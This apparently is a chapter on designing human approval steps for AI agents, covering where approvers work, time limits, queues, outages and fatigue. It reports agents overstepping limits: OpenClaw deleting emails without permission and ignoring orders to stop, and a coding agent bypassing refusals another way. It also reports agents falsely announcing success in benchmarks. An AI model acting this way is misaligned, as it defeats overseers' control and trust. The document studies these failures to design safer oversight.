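If every request required typing the number, approvers would soon do that out of habit too, so only actions that are hard to undo should require it. Refusing should always take a single tap, because if it takes as much typing as approving, the extra effort doesn't make a doubtful approver more willing to refuse.

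## Choosing where the approver should be

An approver may receive a clear request on their phone while they are in a meeting or on a train with a poor signal. They can be distracted there, or cut off from the files, logs and colleagues they need to check whether the action is safe. They may also have no way to stop or undo the action if it goes wrong. These problems need separate remedies, since moving to a quiet room reduces distraction but doesn't give the approver access to a server.

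### Prescribing on and off the ward round

On a hospital ward round, senior doctors go from patient to patient and decide on treatment, while junior doctors enter the prescriptions. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018) compared how prescribers at a London teaching hospital responded to alerts on the round and at other times, mostly in the doctors' office. Observers followed 18 doctors and nurses on three heart wards and recorded 119 alerts. Some prompted prescribers to assess the patient's risk of blood clots, and the rest prompted them to review an antibiotic.

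| Alert | Overrides on the ward round | Overrides at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Blood-clot assessment | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| Antibiotic review | 31 of 41 (76%) | 26 of 44 (59%) |
| Both | 45 of 56 (80%) | 32 of 63 (51%) |

The difference for blood-clot alerts is far too large to be a likely result of chance, but the difference for antibiotic alerts could be one. (The paper's abstract gives 199 alerts and an override rate of 69%, but the counts in its results come to 77 of 119, or 65%.)

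Location, the people present and workload all changed together, so the study can't fully separate their effects. Workload looks like the best explanation. In interviews, prescribers said they had no time to complete a clot assessment before the round moved on, so they did it in the afternoon. The antibiotic alert suited the round better because the doctors were already reviewing medicines. If being at the bedside or with senior doctors had made people dismiss whatever appeared, antibiotic overrides should have risen about as much as clot overrides. They seem to have risen less, although 15 clot alerts is a small sample.

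The presence of colleagues may also have mattered because the senior doctor made the decision while a junior was at the keyboard, so the senior often never saw the alert. The same thing can happen when a team lead in a meeting tells an agent's operator to "just approve it", so whoever makes the decision needs to read the request.

Bell and colleagues did not judge whether the overrides were appropriate, and many may have been sensible postponements. A doctor who overrides the clot alert at nine can still do the assessment at two, but an approver who allows a deletion can't usefully check it afterwards. The "allow" button should therefore never be the easiest way to postpone a request. It needs a "later" button beside it that keeps the action on hold.

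### Chess at home and in the tournament hall

Chess allows a cleaner comparison of locations, because the player has the same information everywhere and a computer can score every move. In *Cognitive Performance in the Home Office*, Künn, Seel and Zegners (2020) studied an online tournament played by eight elite players during the first pandemic lockdown. Most of them had also played in the World Rapid Championships between 2015 and 2019, face to face and with the same time limits. The researchers dropped the first 15 moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and used a chess program to evaluate the position before and after each of the remaining 27,267 moves. They measured each error by how much the move worsened the player's position.

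Players did not make clearly more errors online, but their errors were about 17% larger. This difference in size disappeared when the researchers compared the same players without adjusting for factors such as the complexity of the position and the time left on the clock. Some adjustment is reasonable, since the online games were all between elite players. But playing online may itself change how players spend their time, in which case adjusting for the time left could distort the comparison.

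A larger analysis by the same researchers also found worse play online. According to Sunday Observer's *Working from home increases your risk of making mistakes* (2021), it covered nearly 215,000 moves, and the effect was strongest when tournaments first went online, then faded as players adapted. This analysis makes a real effect more likely, but the fading suggests that the effect is partly due to the setting being new.

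Distraction is an unlikely cause, because officials watched the online players by webcam and noise was low in both settings. Künn and colleagues suggest that the online players lacked the pressure and intensity of a hall full of rivals. Few approvers have that at their desks anyway. The pandemic could also have affected the players, though the researchers think it had little effect on wealthy professionals.

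In *The Effects of Mind-Wandering, Cognitive Load, and Task Engagement*, people who did a memory task online reported much more frequent mind-wandering than people tested in person, but they performed no worse on the main task. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Homeworking for radiologists* (2023) lists time without interruptions among the benefits of working from home.

I therefore wouldn't assume that a home office is a worse place to approve from. None of these studies tested people in a café, on a train or in a meeting, where approvers are probably more distracted and may not want to open a sensitive file in view of strangers.

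### Radiologists far from the patient

Radiologists often read emergency scans for hospitals they never visit. *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* (Storjohann, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) studied a German university hospital whose on-call radiologists read scans of its own patients and of patients at eight smaller hospitals. *The accuracy of interpretation of emergency abdominal CT in adult patients* (Howlett, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2017), a British audit, compared hospitals' own consultants with radiologists who worked off site for outsourcing companies. *Discrepancy Rates in Acute Abdominal CT* (Redman, Ntampakis and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison at one London hospital. The table shows how many reports contained a serious error, which each study defined differently.

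| Study | Hospital's own patients or staff | Remote patients or outsourced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Storjohann and colleagues | 335 of 5,509 (6.1%) | 98 of 1,700 (5.8%) |
| Howlett and colleagues | 85 of 2,734 (3.1%) | 34 of 391 (8.7%) |
| Redman and colleagues | 7 of 31 (23%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |

The German study is the most informative, because the same 20 radiologists read both groups of scans. For remote patients they could phone the referring doctor, but they had no earlier scans and no contact with the patient. They still did about as well, and a true increase in serious errors of more than about one percentage point is unlikely. The study did not test the effect of the radiologists' surroundings, since only the distance to the patient varied.

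There are two reasons for caution about this null result. The senior colleague who checked each report the next day probably lacked the earlier scans too, so neither reader could have noticed an error that only those scans would reveal. The comparison also left out reports that somebody had changed before the check, which were 3.9% of in-house reports and 1.2% of remote ones. Storjohann and colleagues attribute the extra in-house changes to immediate feedback from clinicians, so working near colleagues may have led to corrections that the final figures don't count.

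In the British audit, outsourced radiologists were 2.8 times as likely as on-site consultants to make a major error. They also did worse than on-site trainees, who made major errors in 4.6% of reports. But these were different people working for different employers. Howlett and colleagues mention heavy workloads, fatigue and work outside a radiologist's specialty as possible causes, along with missing images and a lack of contact with the clinical team. The audit found little sign that trainees did better when they had discussed a scan with a consultant. Discussion may still have helped, because trainees presumably asked about the harder scans.

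In the London study, by contrast, the outsourced reports had fewer errors, but the difference could be due to chance. The published error rates of 9.9% and 5.6% are too low for both groups because the study divided each group's errors by all 71 scans instead of by that group's own total. The in-house radiologists also worked during the day and the outsourced ones out of hours, so even a clear difference could not have been attributed to location alone.

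Studies of pathologists come closer to comparing home with the workplace. The review *Digital Pathology* describes a study in which pathologists working from home agreed almost completely with diagnoses made from glass slides, although 42% of them used screens smaller than 14 inches. *Integrated digital pathology at scale* reports full agreement on major diagnoses in a validation study that included remote review. People who know they are validating a system may take more care than usual, but these studies are reasonable evidence that specialists can decide well at home if they have the material they need.

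The radiologists and pathologists in these studies always had the scan or slide. An approver without access to the repository or the database may lack the equivalent, and the studies provide no evidence that anyone decides well without it. The Royal College of Radiologists advises that a home reader should have the same images, records, software and phone connections as at the hospital, with prompt technical support. It also warns that degraded images are most dangerous when the software doesn't clearly label them. An approver who sees an old copy of a log also needs to know that it is old.

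### Stopping an agent from somewhere else

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described losing control of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Yue had told it to confirm before acting. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the same workflow had run well for weeks on a test inbox. On the real inbox, the agent began deleting messages without asking and ignored Yue's orders to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote in a post quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), which also described running to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. A screenshot in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* shows Yue later telling the agent that it stopped only after Yue killed all the processes on that computer.

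These accounts all rely on Yue's own posts, and they differ on the damage. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails, while an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds were deleted. One case also can't show how often people fail to stop an agent remotely.

It does illustrate how the failure can happen. According to the AI Incident Database, Yue said the agent had lost the instruction to ask first during context compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limit. The requirement to ask was only a sentence in that conversation. In a proper approval step, software outside the model keeps the action blocked even if the model loses the instruction.

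The orders to stop had a similar weakness, because they worked only if the agent obeyed them. Typing the same orders at the Mac mini might have failed too. At the computer, the approver could end the program without the agent's cooperation, but a phone with remote access to the computer could have allowed the same. So the approver's location matters mainly because it determines which controls they have.

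A stop button for remote use should therefore end the agent's process or withdraw its access to the email account. It should also confirm when the agent has stopped, because a message marked "sent" doesn't prove that. Stopping the agent quickly matters too, because one that deletes two emails a second will delete 240 in the two minutes its user might need to reach the computer. The delay would do much less harm if deleted emails went to a bin that the agent cannot empty.

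Approvers should also be more cautious when they can't undo an action. Allowing a doubtful request is reasonable if they could fix a mistake by restoring files in five minutes. They should refuse or postpone the same request if they are somewhere they can neither stop nor reverse the action.

### Three questions for any location

A team can test the places its approvers use, such as home, a customer's office or the train to work. Somebody should run each check below in each place, on the device an approver would have there, because a login that works in the office may fail on another network.

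| Question | What to try | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Can the approver see the evidence? | Open the files, logs and backup records behind a recent request | Keep the request on hold until the approver can open them |
| Can they reach someone who knows the system? | Contact that person and time how long a useful answer takes | Allow only actions the approver fully understands without help |
| Can they halt the action? | Start a harmless long-running job, stop it, and confirm on the host computer that it has ended | Allow only actions that are harmless or easy to reverse |

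How much each question matters depends on the action. For an irreversible action such as sending an email, the evidence and perhaps a colleague's advice matter most. But someone watching a job that rewrites a million records over an hour can stop it after the first thousand. For jobs like that, the software should check that the approver's stop control is connected before it accepts an approval, and pause the job if the connection drops.

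Suppose an approver on a train gets a request to delete old branches. The app shows that two of the branches contain a colleague's unmerged work, and the colleague doesn't answer. The deletion would finish in under a second, so a stop button wouldn't help. If the repository keeps deleted branches for 30 days, the approver could allow the deletion and tell the colleague. If it doesn't, the approver can leave the branches in place until the colleague replies.

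## Setting time limits, including during incidents

The approver on the train could wait for the colleague's reply because the branch deletion had no deadline. Other requests have deadlines, and an approval step can add one by showing a countdown. A time limit keeps agents from sitting idle but gives the approver less time to check the request.

### How accuracy depends on time

Up to a point, people who take longer over a decision make fewer mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. In a simple model, the approver gathers evidence at a steady rate, and the random errors in each piece partly cancel out. As a result, d′, which measures how well the approver tells safe actions from unsafe ones, grows with the square root of the time spent. Halving the time lowers d′ by 29%, and doubling it raises d′ by 41%. The first minute of checking therefore raises d′ much more than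 the tenth.

Some checks give a result only when they finish, so an approver who stops a two-minute test after 90 seconds learns nothing from it. Time pressure can also make approvers willing to approve on weaker evidence.

A countdown limits the time for each request, and a team can usually remove it by changing a setting. When a queue grows, no single request has a time limit, but the approver can see the others waiting. Pressure to deliver comes from outside the approval step, for example from a customer who expects a release tonight. Most experiments use countdowns because they are easy to control, so the results apply less directly to queues and delivery dates.

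### Following AI advice against the clock

An approver judges an action that a machine has proposed, sometimes with an automated reviewer's recommendation beside it, so studies of people who receive AI advice are a fairly close comparison. Many of these studies test for automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as infallible and follow it instead of looking for more information.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens. Each puzzle gave the alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

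In the main experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to solve as many puzzles as they could. Some, chosen at random, saw two timers, one for the whole session and one recommending 60 seconds per puzzle. When the 60 seconds ran out, the digits turned red, but people could carry on. A best answer scored 1 and a second-best answer scored 0.5. The table leaves out a group whose type of help varied from puzzle to puzzle.

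| When the AI's recommendation appeared | Timers | Wrong or second-best recommendations followed | Seconds per puzzle | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | – | 86 | 0.66 |
| Never | Yes | – | 44 | 0.51 |
| With the puzzle | No | 41% | 76 | 0.77 |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 59% | 41 | 0.74 |
| After the person's own first answer | No | 36% | 79 | 0.79 |
| After the person's own first answer | Yes | 44% | 55 | 0.76 |

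When people saw the recommendation together with the puzzle, the timers led them to copy about seven more bad answers per 100 puzzles. Their average score hardly fell, partly because a second-best medicine still earned half a point, and they worked almost twice as fast. That trade-off is good in a game but could be terrible for an approver, because the harm from a single action can outweigh the time saved by hundreds of quick approvals.

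Both groups had the same 20 minutes, so these differences came from the timers on the screen. That is a good reason not to show an approver a countdown unless something happens when it reaches zero.

An earlier experiment with 159 people found a smaller effect. Participants alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. They followed 51% of bad recommendations without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had worked with the timers stayed fast in later shifts without them, which would have hidden part of the effect. If approvers react the same way, a countdown on a few urgent requests could lead them to rush the others.

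People seem to follow fewer bad recommendations when they are asked for their own answer first. With the timers on, those who answered first followed 44% instead of 59%, and took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. An approval step has to show the agent's proposal, but it can hide the automated reviewer's verdict until the approver has made a choice.

Specialists also rely on AI advice under time pressure. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked without AI, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

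On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), the average shift towards the AI was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. The larger shift didn't make the estimates clearly worse. With the AI, the average error rose from 11.7 to 12.2 percentage points under the countdown, which could be due to chance. Without the AI, it rose from 13.6 to 15.3.

To measure automation bias, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one kind of DNA test requires. They counted the cases in which someone's first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold but they then followed a wrong AI estimate to the other side. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates (7%), 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without. The errors in these cases averaged 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.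 Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 changes may just be day-to-day variation in people's estimates.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, analysed the same data further. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the person's own earlier estimate, and its influence grew under the countdown. More experienced people relied less on the AI's estimate. An agent's explanation of why its command is safe may similarly influence a hurried approver.

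### Why pressure doesn't always do harm

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of photos for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both were of the same person. After answering, people saw the answer of a face recognition system that they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own. They switched on 17.7% of the two-second pairs and 14.8% of the ten-second pairs. Their final accuracy was almost the same, at 77.6% and 79.8% respectively.

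There was no clear evidence that people accepted more of the system's mistakes when they had less time to view the photos, but the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time. In the raw figures, wrong verdicts did more harm after the shorter viewing. Accuracy fell by 44% from the first answer to the final one for pairs shown for two seconds, and by 31% for pairs shown for ten seconds. The photos also disappeared before people answered, and there was no time limit on answering. The experiment therefore tested the effect of seeing the photos briefly more than the effect of having to decide quickly.

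Earlier results conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. Swaroop and colleagues describe research in which people who had less time to revise their own first answer usually relied less on the AI. A plausible explanation is that people in a hurry stick with whichever answer came first, whether it was the machine's or their own. At an approval step the agent's proposal comes first, so time pressure will probably lead to more approvals.

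Some time pressure may be useful. *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025) summarises some studies in which time pressure sharpened people's focus and others in which it raised anxiety and errors. In one study of risky choices, people under high pressure spent more time on the negative information, so pressure could make an approver more likely to refuse.

Researchers have started to use more realistic deadlines. In *Offloading Score* (2026), 40 people had either one hour or four to build web applications with any AI tools they liked. The researchers wanted to validate a measure of reliance on AI, and assumed that people rely on it more when time is short. But people who rely more on AI don't necessarily make more mistakes, so this measure can't replace the evidence about mistakes that approvers need.

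### Approvals given to meet a deadline

Developers say they review less when a delivery is due. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42% of respondents sometimes skipped or only partly read the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. In accounts collected for *Looks Fine to Me*, people short of time cared more about finishing the task than about how the agent had produced the result. Some kept prompting and approving while checking only whether the result worked, so a log full of prompts and approvals is poor evidence of careful review.

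Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure instead of a lasting preference. Software that learns from past answers which actions to allow could therefore mistake 40 hurried approvals on the evening before a launch for a lasting preference.

A team can make permissions granted before a release or during an outage expire when the release or outage is over. The approval step should offer "always allow" only when the approver isn't working against a deadline.

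### How a queue creates time pressure

Even without a countdown, a long queue can make an approver hurry. An approver who needs four minutes per request can handle 15 an hour. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random, the time each one takes varies at random, and the approver answers them in order. The average time from request to answer, including the check itself, is then:

average time in hours = 1 / (15 − requests per hour)

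At 12 requests an hour, the average time to an answer is 20 minutes, and an average of 4 requests are unanswered at any time. At 14 an hour, the average time rises to 60 minutes and the average number unanswered to 14. At 15 or more, the queue keeps growing.

The approver can shorten the wait by spending less time on each request. In the table below, 14 requests arrive every hour. The first row gives approver A's catch rate and false refusal rate from the earlier example. The other rows use the square-root model to estimate both rates if A spends less time and the cutoff c stays the same.

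| Time per check | Average time to an answer | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 60 minutes | 70% | 2% |
| 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 64% | 3% |
| 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 56% | 5% |
| 1 minute | 1.3 minutes | 45% | 8% |

Spending one minute less on each check cuts the time to an answer from an hour to ten minutes, but lowers the catch rate by six percentage points. Everyone waiting for an agent notices the quicker answers, while the extra harmful actions approved may stay hidden for weeks. The catch rate falls further if A avoids extra refusals because they start arguments. With false refusals held at 2%, two-minute checks would catch only about 41% of harmful requests.

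These figures illustrate the trade-off and don't predict how a real approver would perform. The queueing model overstates the wait when a few agents each stop until they get an answer, because a stopped agent sends no new requests. It understates the wait when requests come in bursts. Uneven checking times also lengthen the wait. If every check took exactly four minutes, the average time to an answer at 14 requests an hour would be 32 minutes instead of 60. Giving long investigations to a separate approver can therefore help.

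The lasting remedies are more approvers or fewer requests. Telling the approver to work faster only moves the team down the table.

### Why delay costs more during an outage

During incident response, when engineers are restoring a failing service, a late answer from the approver leaves the agent idle and customers without the service for longer. *Dear researchers* (Hochstein, 2026) explains that this urgency lowers the standard of evidence. Engineers looking for a bug want to find the cause and fix it permanently, but during an outage they undo a recent change on much weaker evidence because they want to get the service working again.

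Hochstein gives the example of an outage at the social network Bluesky in April 2026. The system had run out of ports for its internal connections. Before the engineers understood why, they made it choose a random local address for each connection, which made many more ports available. One of them wrote that this workaround was "insane but did the job". They removed it after fixing the real cause.

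A rough calculation shows when a check is worth the delay. If an outage costs $2,000 a minute, taking five minutes to check the proposed repair properly costs $10,000.

- An agent proposes to undo the latest release. There is a 40% chance that this is the wrong repair, and putting the release back would take four minutes, or $8,000. Skipping the check costs $3,200 on average, so the approver should allow the repair immediately.
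- An agent proposes to rebuild a database. There is a 5% chance that this destroys orders worth $500,000, so skipping the check costs $25,000 on average. Even a check that catches only half of such mistakes is worth the delay.

The approver should therefore check the database repair first, although it is much less likely to be a mistake.

### What engineers did during an outage at Etsy

In the thesis *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, Allspaw (2015) reconstructed how engineers handled an outage at the online marketplace Etsy during the holiday shopping season. Eight engineers took part, according to *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), a blog summary of the thesis. Allspaw compared their chat messages, the graphs they opened and the changes they made, then interviewed them, using these records to help them remember.

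Shortly after 1 p.m. on 4 December 2014, Etsy's personalised homepage stopped working and customers saw a generic one. By 1:18 the engineers had noticed that the data for the page's sidebar was loading very slowly. A minute later they were discussing whether to switch the sidebar off. It took them until 1:32 to trace the errors to a single closed shop, and until 1:36 to find that a post on the company blog linked to it. After 2:00 they turned the sidebar back on but left its blog section off overnight while they changed the code.

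Almost everything the engineers did was meant to limit the damage and stabilise the site before restoring it fully. They twice released a change before the automated tests had finished, but they decided on changes to the live site mainly by agreeing on them with colleagues. Allspaw identifies a rule of thumb that engineers use when time is short: they rely more on another person's review than on automated tests.

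The study covers one outage handled by experienced colleagues, and it didn't measure how often such decisions turn out to be wrong. But it shows that people under severe time pressure can drop a slow check and keep a quick one. During an outage, a second person may realistically have 30 seconds to read the proposed command, even when there is no time for a 20-minute test run.

### When an AI agent proposes the repair

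AI agents now investigate many incidents before a person has formed a view. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, describe an agent at Amazon that typically posted its first comment 36 seconds after an incident ticket arrived. The study covered 232 incidents over 17 weeks, and eight on-call engineers still made all the decisions. The study can't show whether the agent saved time, because it had no comparison group and the weekly average time to resolve an automatic alarm ranged from less than a day to almost 13 days.

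The evidence of speed is better for larger systems. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that finds the causes of incidents but leaves repairs to people. The agent typically produced its first useful hypothesis after seven minutes. The time from detection to mitigation was about 52% shorter for incidents in which it assisted, though these may have differed from other incidents in other ways.

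A fast diagnosis can still be wrong. Diviner named the exact cause in 45% of scored cases and gave a useful direction in 60%. *KRCA* (2026) reports that an agent at the Chinese video company Kuaishou identified both the faulty service and the type of failure in 82% of 483 incidents. The two studies scored different things, so the rates aren't comparable. Hochstein finds such tools inconsistent and says it is hard to tell from their output how far to trust them.

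A convincing wrong diagnosis can be worse than none. Ghosh and colleagues point out that engineers keep investigating when a result is unresolved, but a plausible, unsupported diagnosis can divert them and delay the repair. The experiments on AI advice suggest a quick precaution, which is for engineers to write down their own best explanation in one line before opening the agent's diagnosis for a risky repair.

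Agents are less reliable at carrying out repairs. GPT-6 Astra had the best result on the 20 tasks in *Incident-Arena* (2026), at 65%. Common failures were making repairs that didn't last, announcing success too early and taking actions the rules didn't permit. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), which tests agents on a continuous stream of faults, the best score was 41.3 out of 100. Agents often located a fault but rarely repaired it in time as the load increased.

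Developers seem to want this division of labour. In the survey behind *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), 41% wanted help working out which services an incident affected and what might have caused it, but respondents did not want agents to change live systems without human oversight.

### What to do when nobody answers in time

Allowing the action by default would let harmful actions through whenever the approver is busy. The other choices suit different situations:

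| At the time limit, the software | Suitable when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the action | The action would be useless or unsafe later | The agent tries another way to do the same thing |
| Holds the action | Nothing gets worse while it waits | The situation changes, or the request is forgotten |
| Escalates to another person | Delay is costly and the action is hard to undo | The new person lacks context |
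| Takes a reversible interim step | Damage is growing and a safe step can limit it | The step fails, or stays in place for good |

A refusal has to block other ways of getting the same result as well as the command itself. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent eventually stopped asking and carried on another way, and the developer couldn't tell whether it still respected the limits. After a timeout, the software should also block other ways of getting the result, and it should tell the agent that nobody has answered.

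Holding is the best default for ordinary work. Before choosing a time limit, the team should compare it with the length of the queue. In the queue example, 22% of requests would take longer than 30 minutes to get an answer if 12 arrived an hour, and 61% would if 14 did. With a 30-minute limit, somewhat fewer than that would expire, because expired requests leave the queue. But the timeout rule could still settle a large share of the decisions, so the team would have to judge the safety of the approval process by that rule.

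Escalation also takes time. Allspaw (2021) notes that bringing another responder up to speed takes attention away from the incident. Suppose a disk will be full in 30 minutes. If a second engineer needs ten minutes to understand the problem and four to decide, and the repair takes six, the software has to escalate within the first ten minutes. It should send a summary written for a newcomer and choose someone who isn't already behind on the same queue.

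*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) proposes a system that chooses between acting, escalating, gathering more evidence and doing nothing. The choice depends on how busy the on-call engineers are, how important the service is and how certain the diagnosis is. Escalating less to busy engineers is sensible only if the actions they don't review stay blocked or the team has already judged them safe. Otherwise, agents would take the most unreviewed actions at the busiest times.

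An interim step, such as switching off Etsy's sidebar, limits the damage while people keep looking for the cause. The team should decide in advance which steps qualify. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) suggests dividing permitted repairs into low-risk and high-risk ones, behind a gate that the agent cannot bypass. The team should test how to undo each low-risk step, because some only look reversible. Restarting a server, for example, can erase evidence of what went wrong. Since agents tend to announce success too early, the software should measure the service itself to check whether the step worked.

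The approver should see, next to any deadline, the reason for it and what will happen if nobody answers in time. For example, the approver might see "The disk will be full at about 14:40. If nobody answers by 14:20, this request goes to the database team."

Suppose an agent finds that a faulty job is overwriting 500 customer records a minute. It proposes to pause the job and restore the records from last night's backup. The software should split this into two requests. If nobody answers the request to pause within two minutes, the software pauses the job anyway, because the team has approved that step in advance and anyone can reverse it. By then the job has damaged 1,000 records, compared with 15,000 after half an hour. Restoring the backup could erase today's orders, so that request goes to the database's owner and waits for their answer.

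## Asking people at night and on call

Some requests have a deadline before morning and no safe interim step, so the software has to wake somebody. Three different effects, all commonly called "fatigue", can then impair the approver:

- **Sleep inertia** is the temporary impairment of thinking just after waking. It fades within minutes or tens of minutes, and it affects people who have slept well too.
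- **Lost sleep** impairs people more the longer they stay awake. The body clock adds to this by lowering alertness in the early hours of the morning.
- **Decision fatigue** is a supposed decline in judgement after many decisions, at any time of day.

Grogginess after waking, lack of sleep and decision fatigue need different remedies. Waiting half an hour helps an approver who has just woken up, but not one who has been awake since the previous morning. A short break might relieve decision fatigue, but it doesn't replace a night's sleep.

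### The first minutes after an alarm

*The Effects of Sleep Inertia on Decision-Making Performance* (Pisani and Bruck, Fire Code Reform Centre, 1997) describes the most relevant experiment on sleep inertia. Twelve people aged 18 to 30 spent a night in a sleep laboratory. A fire alarm woke each of them twice, once from deep sleep and once from REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams.

After each alarm they played a computer game in which they commanded a fire crew. They had to send a truck and a helicopter to protect houses and trees while the wind kept changing. Each round lasted three minutes, and the score counted only what they saved beyond what would have survived without action. The table compares these scores with their scores when fully awake, either the evening before or after breakfast.

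| Minutes after waking | After deep sleep | After REM sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 51% | 65% |
| 3–6 | 75% | 83% |
| 6–9 | 68% | 97% |
| 9–12 | 74% | 75% |
| 12–15 | 96% | 104% |

With only 12 people, the changes in scores after the first three minutes may be due to chance. The low scores at the start are much more convincing, because the drop is large and appears after both kinds of sleep.

In the game, the fire spreads while the player hesitates, so slow decisions lower the score even if they are right. The 51% therefore doesn't mean that a woken approver would catch half as many harmful actions. The impairment may also have been worse because the players stayed in bed under a very dim light and the alarm stopped as soon as they were awake. Pisani and Bruck note that activity and bright light might reduce sleep inertia.

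Bruck and Pisani's later paper, *The effects of sleep inertia on decision-making performance* (1999), reports the same 51% for the first minutes, but finds that performance stayed impaired for at least 30 minutes and may still have been 20% below normal at the end of that time. Fifteen minutes is therefore an optimistic estimate of how long an approver needs to recover.

### How long the impairment lasts

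*Duration of sleep inertia* (Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 70 studies for the European aviation regulator, which wanted to know how soon after waking a pilot can take over. In 36 of the 45 studies that measured duration, the impairment was gone within 35 minutes, and in some there was none. Most of these studies tested reaction time, arithmetic or memory. The review classifies only Bruck and Pisani's study as a test of decision-making, so it adds little independent evidence about how long decision-making stays impaired.

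Short sleep can prolong the impairment after waking. In one experiment that Fischer and colleagues describe, people who slept normally recovered within 10 to 20 minutes, while people limited to 5.6 hours of sleep per day needed more than 70 minutes. In a hospital study, junior doctors who had slept about two hours while on call still had slower reactions an hour after waking. An engineer who has slept badly for several nights may therefore need much longer to recover than a rested colleague.

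The hour of waking also affects sleep inertia. *An endogenous circadian rhythm in sleep inertia results in greatest cognitive impairment* (2008) reports on 12 adults who lived on a 28-hour day in a laboratory, so they slept at every phase of their body clocks. Researchers woke them three times in each sleep period and counted how many sums they solved in two minutes. Their improvement over the first 20 minutes after waking, which shows how much sleep inertia had impaired them, was 3.6 times as large between about 11 p.m. and 3 a.m. as between 3 and 7 p.m. Studies of afternoon naps therefore probably understate the effect of being paged at night.

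Evidence from people at work is more encouraging. A researcher tested 43 anaesthetists who napped during 75 night shifts at a Swedish hospital. Their performance returned to normal about 12 minutes after waking, according to a report in the limbic, a medical news site, on a 2019 conference talk. But 5% of the doctors were too impaired to finish the tests, and a real call woke another 25% before anyone could test them. The average may therefore leave out the worst-affected doctors and many of the awakenings that mattered most.

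Thirty minutes is a reasonable wait after waking for an approver who has had a normal night's sleep. Kovac, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings*, suggest the same wait for on-call workers such as firefighters, though they acknowledge that an emergency may not allow it.

Approvers can't reliably judge when they are alert enough to cut the wait short. In Pisani and Bruck's experiment, ratings of sleepiness and clear-headedness did not correlate with the scores. Fischer and colleagues also found no clear link between how impaired people felt and how well they performed. An "I'm awake" button would be a poor test of whether someone is ready to decide.

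### Slow answers and wrong answers

An approver who has just been woken does little harm by being slow but accurate if the action can wait. Fischer and colleagues found that sleep inertia affected speed at least as much as accuracy in 20 of the 21 studies that compared the two, and often didn't affect accuracy at all.

A time limit removes this advantage. If a drowsy approver reads at half speed and has two minutes, they can check only as much as they normally would in one minute. An approval step should therefore give a woken approver a longer limit than it gives the same person at noon.

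Harder judgements may suffer even when people have time. In a military exercise described by Fischer and colleagues, ten junior officers had 15 minutes to plan a response to a surprise attack. They started six minutes after waking at about 3 a.m., having slept for three hours. Ten others did the same exercise in the morning, about an hour after waking from a full night's sleep. Eight of the officers woken at night failed, compared with three of the others. When the situation changed halfway through, four of those woken at night couldn't adapt, while all the others could.

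The woken officers did as well as the others at tasks they had practised, such as recognising threats and preparing an operation. They did worse at separating relevant from irrelevant information and at using the available troops and cover. An approver faces a similar problem when a familiar-looking command has one unusual target. The exercise combined sleep inertia, short sleep and a bad time of day, so it can't show which of them caused the worse performance. With ten people in each group, the difference in failures, taken alone, could be due to chance.

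Being woken doesn't seem to worsen every kind of error. In *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia*, a 2022 study, waking people at night did not strengthen anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number or suggestion one sees. This is a small reason to doubt that woken approvers will simply accept whatever an agent proposes, but a detailed plan with reasons is much more persuasive than a number in an experiment.

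### Long shifts and lost sleep

An approver who stays up all night avoids sleep inertia but has to decide when the body clock makes people least alert. *Sleep loss and performance of anaesthesia trainees and specialists* (2008) followed 48 anaesthetists for two weeks. The trainees reacted more slowly after night shifts than after day shifts. The specialists' reactions slowed steadily over 12 consecutive working days, although they lost less than an hour of sleep a day. The study did not establish whether slower reactions made anaesthesia less safe.

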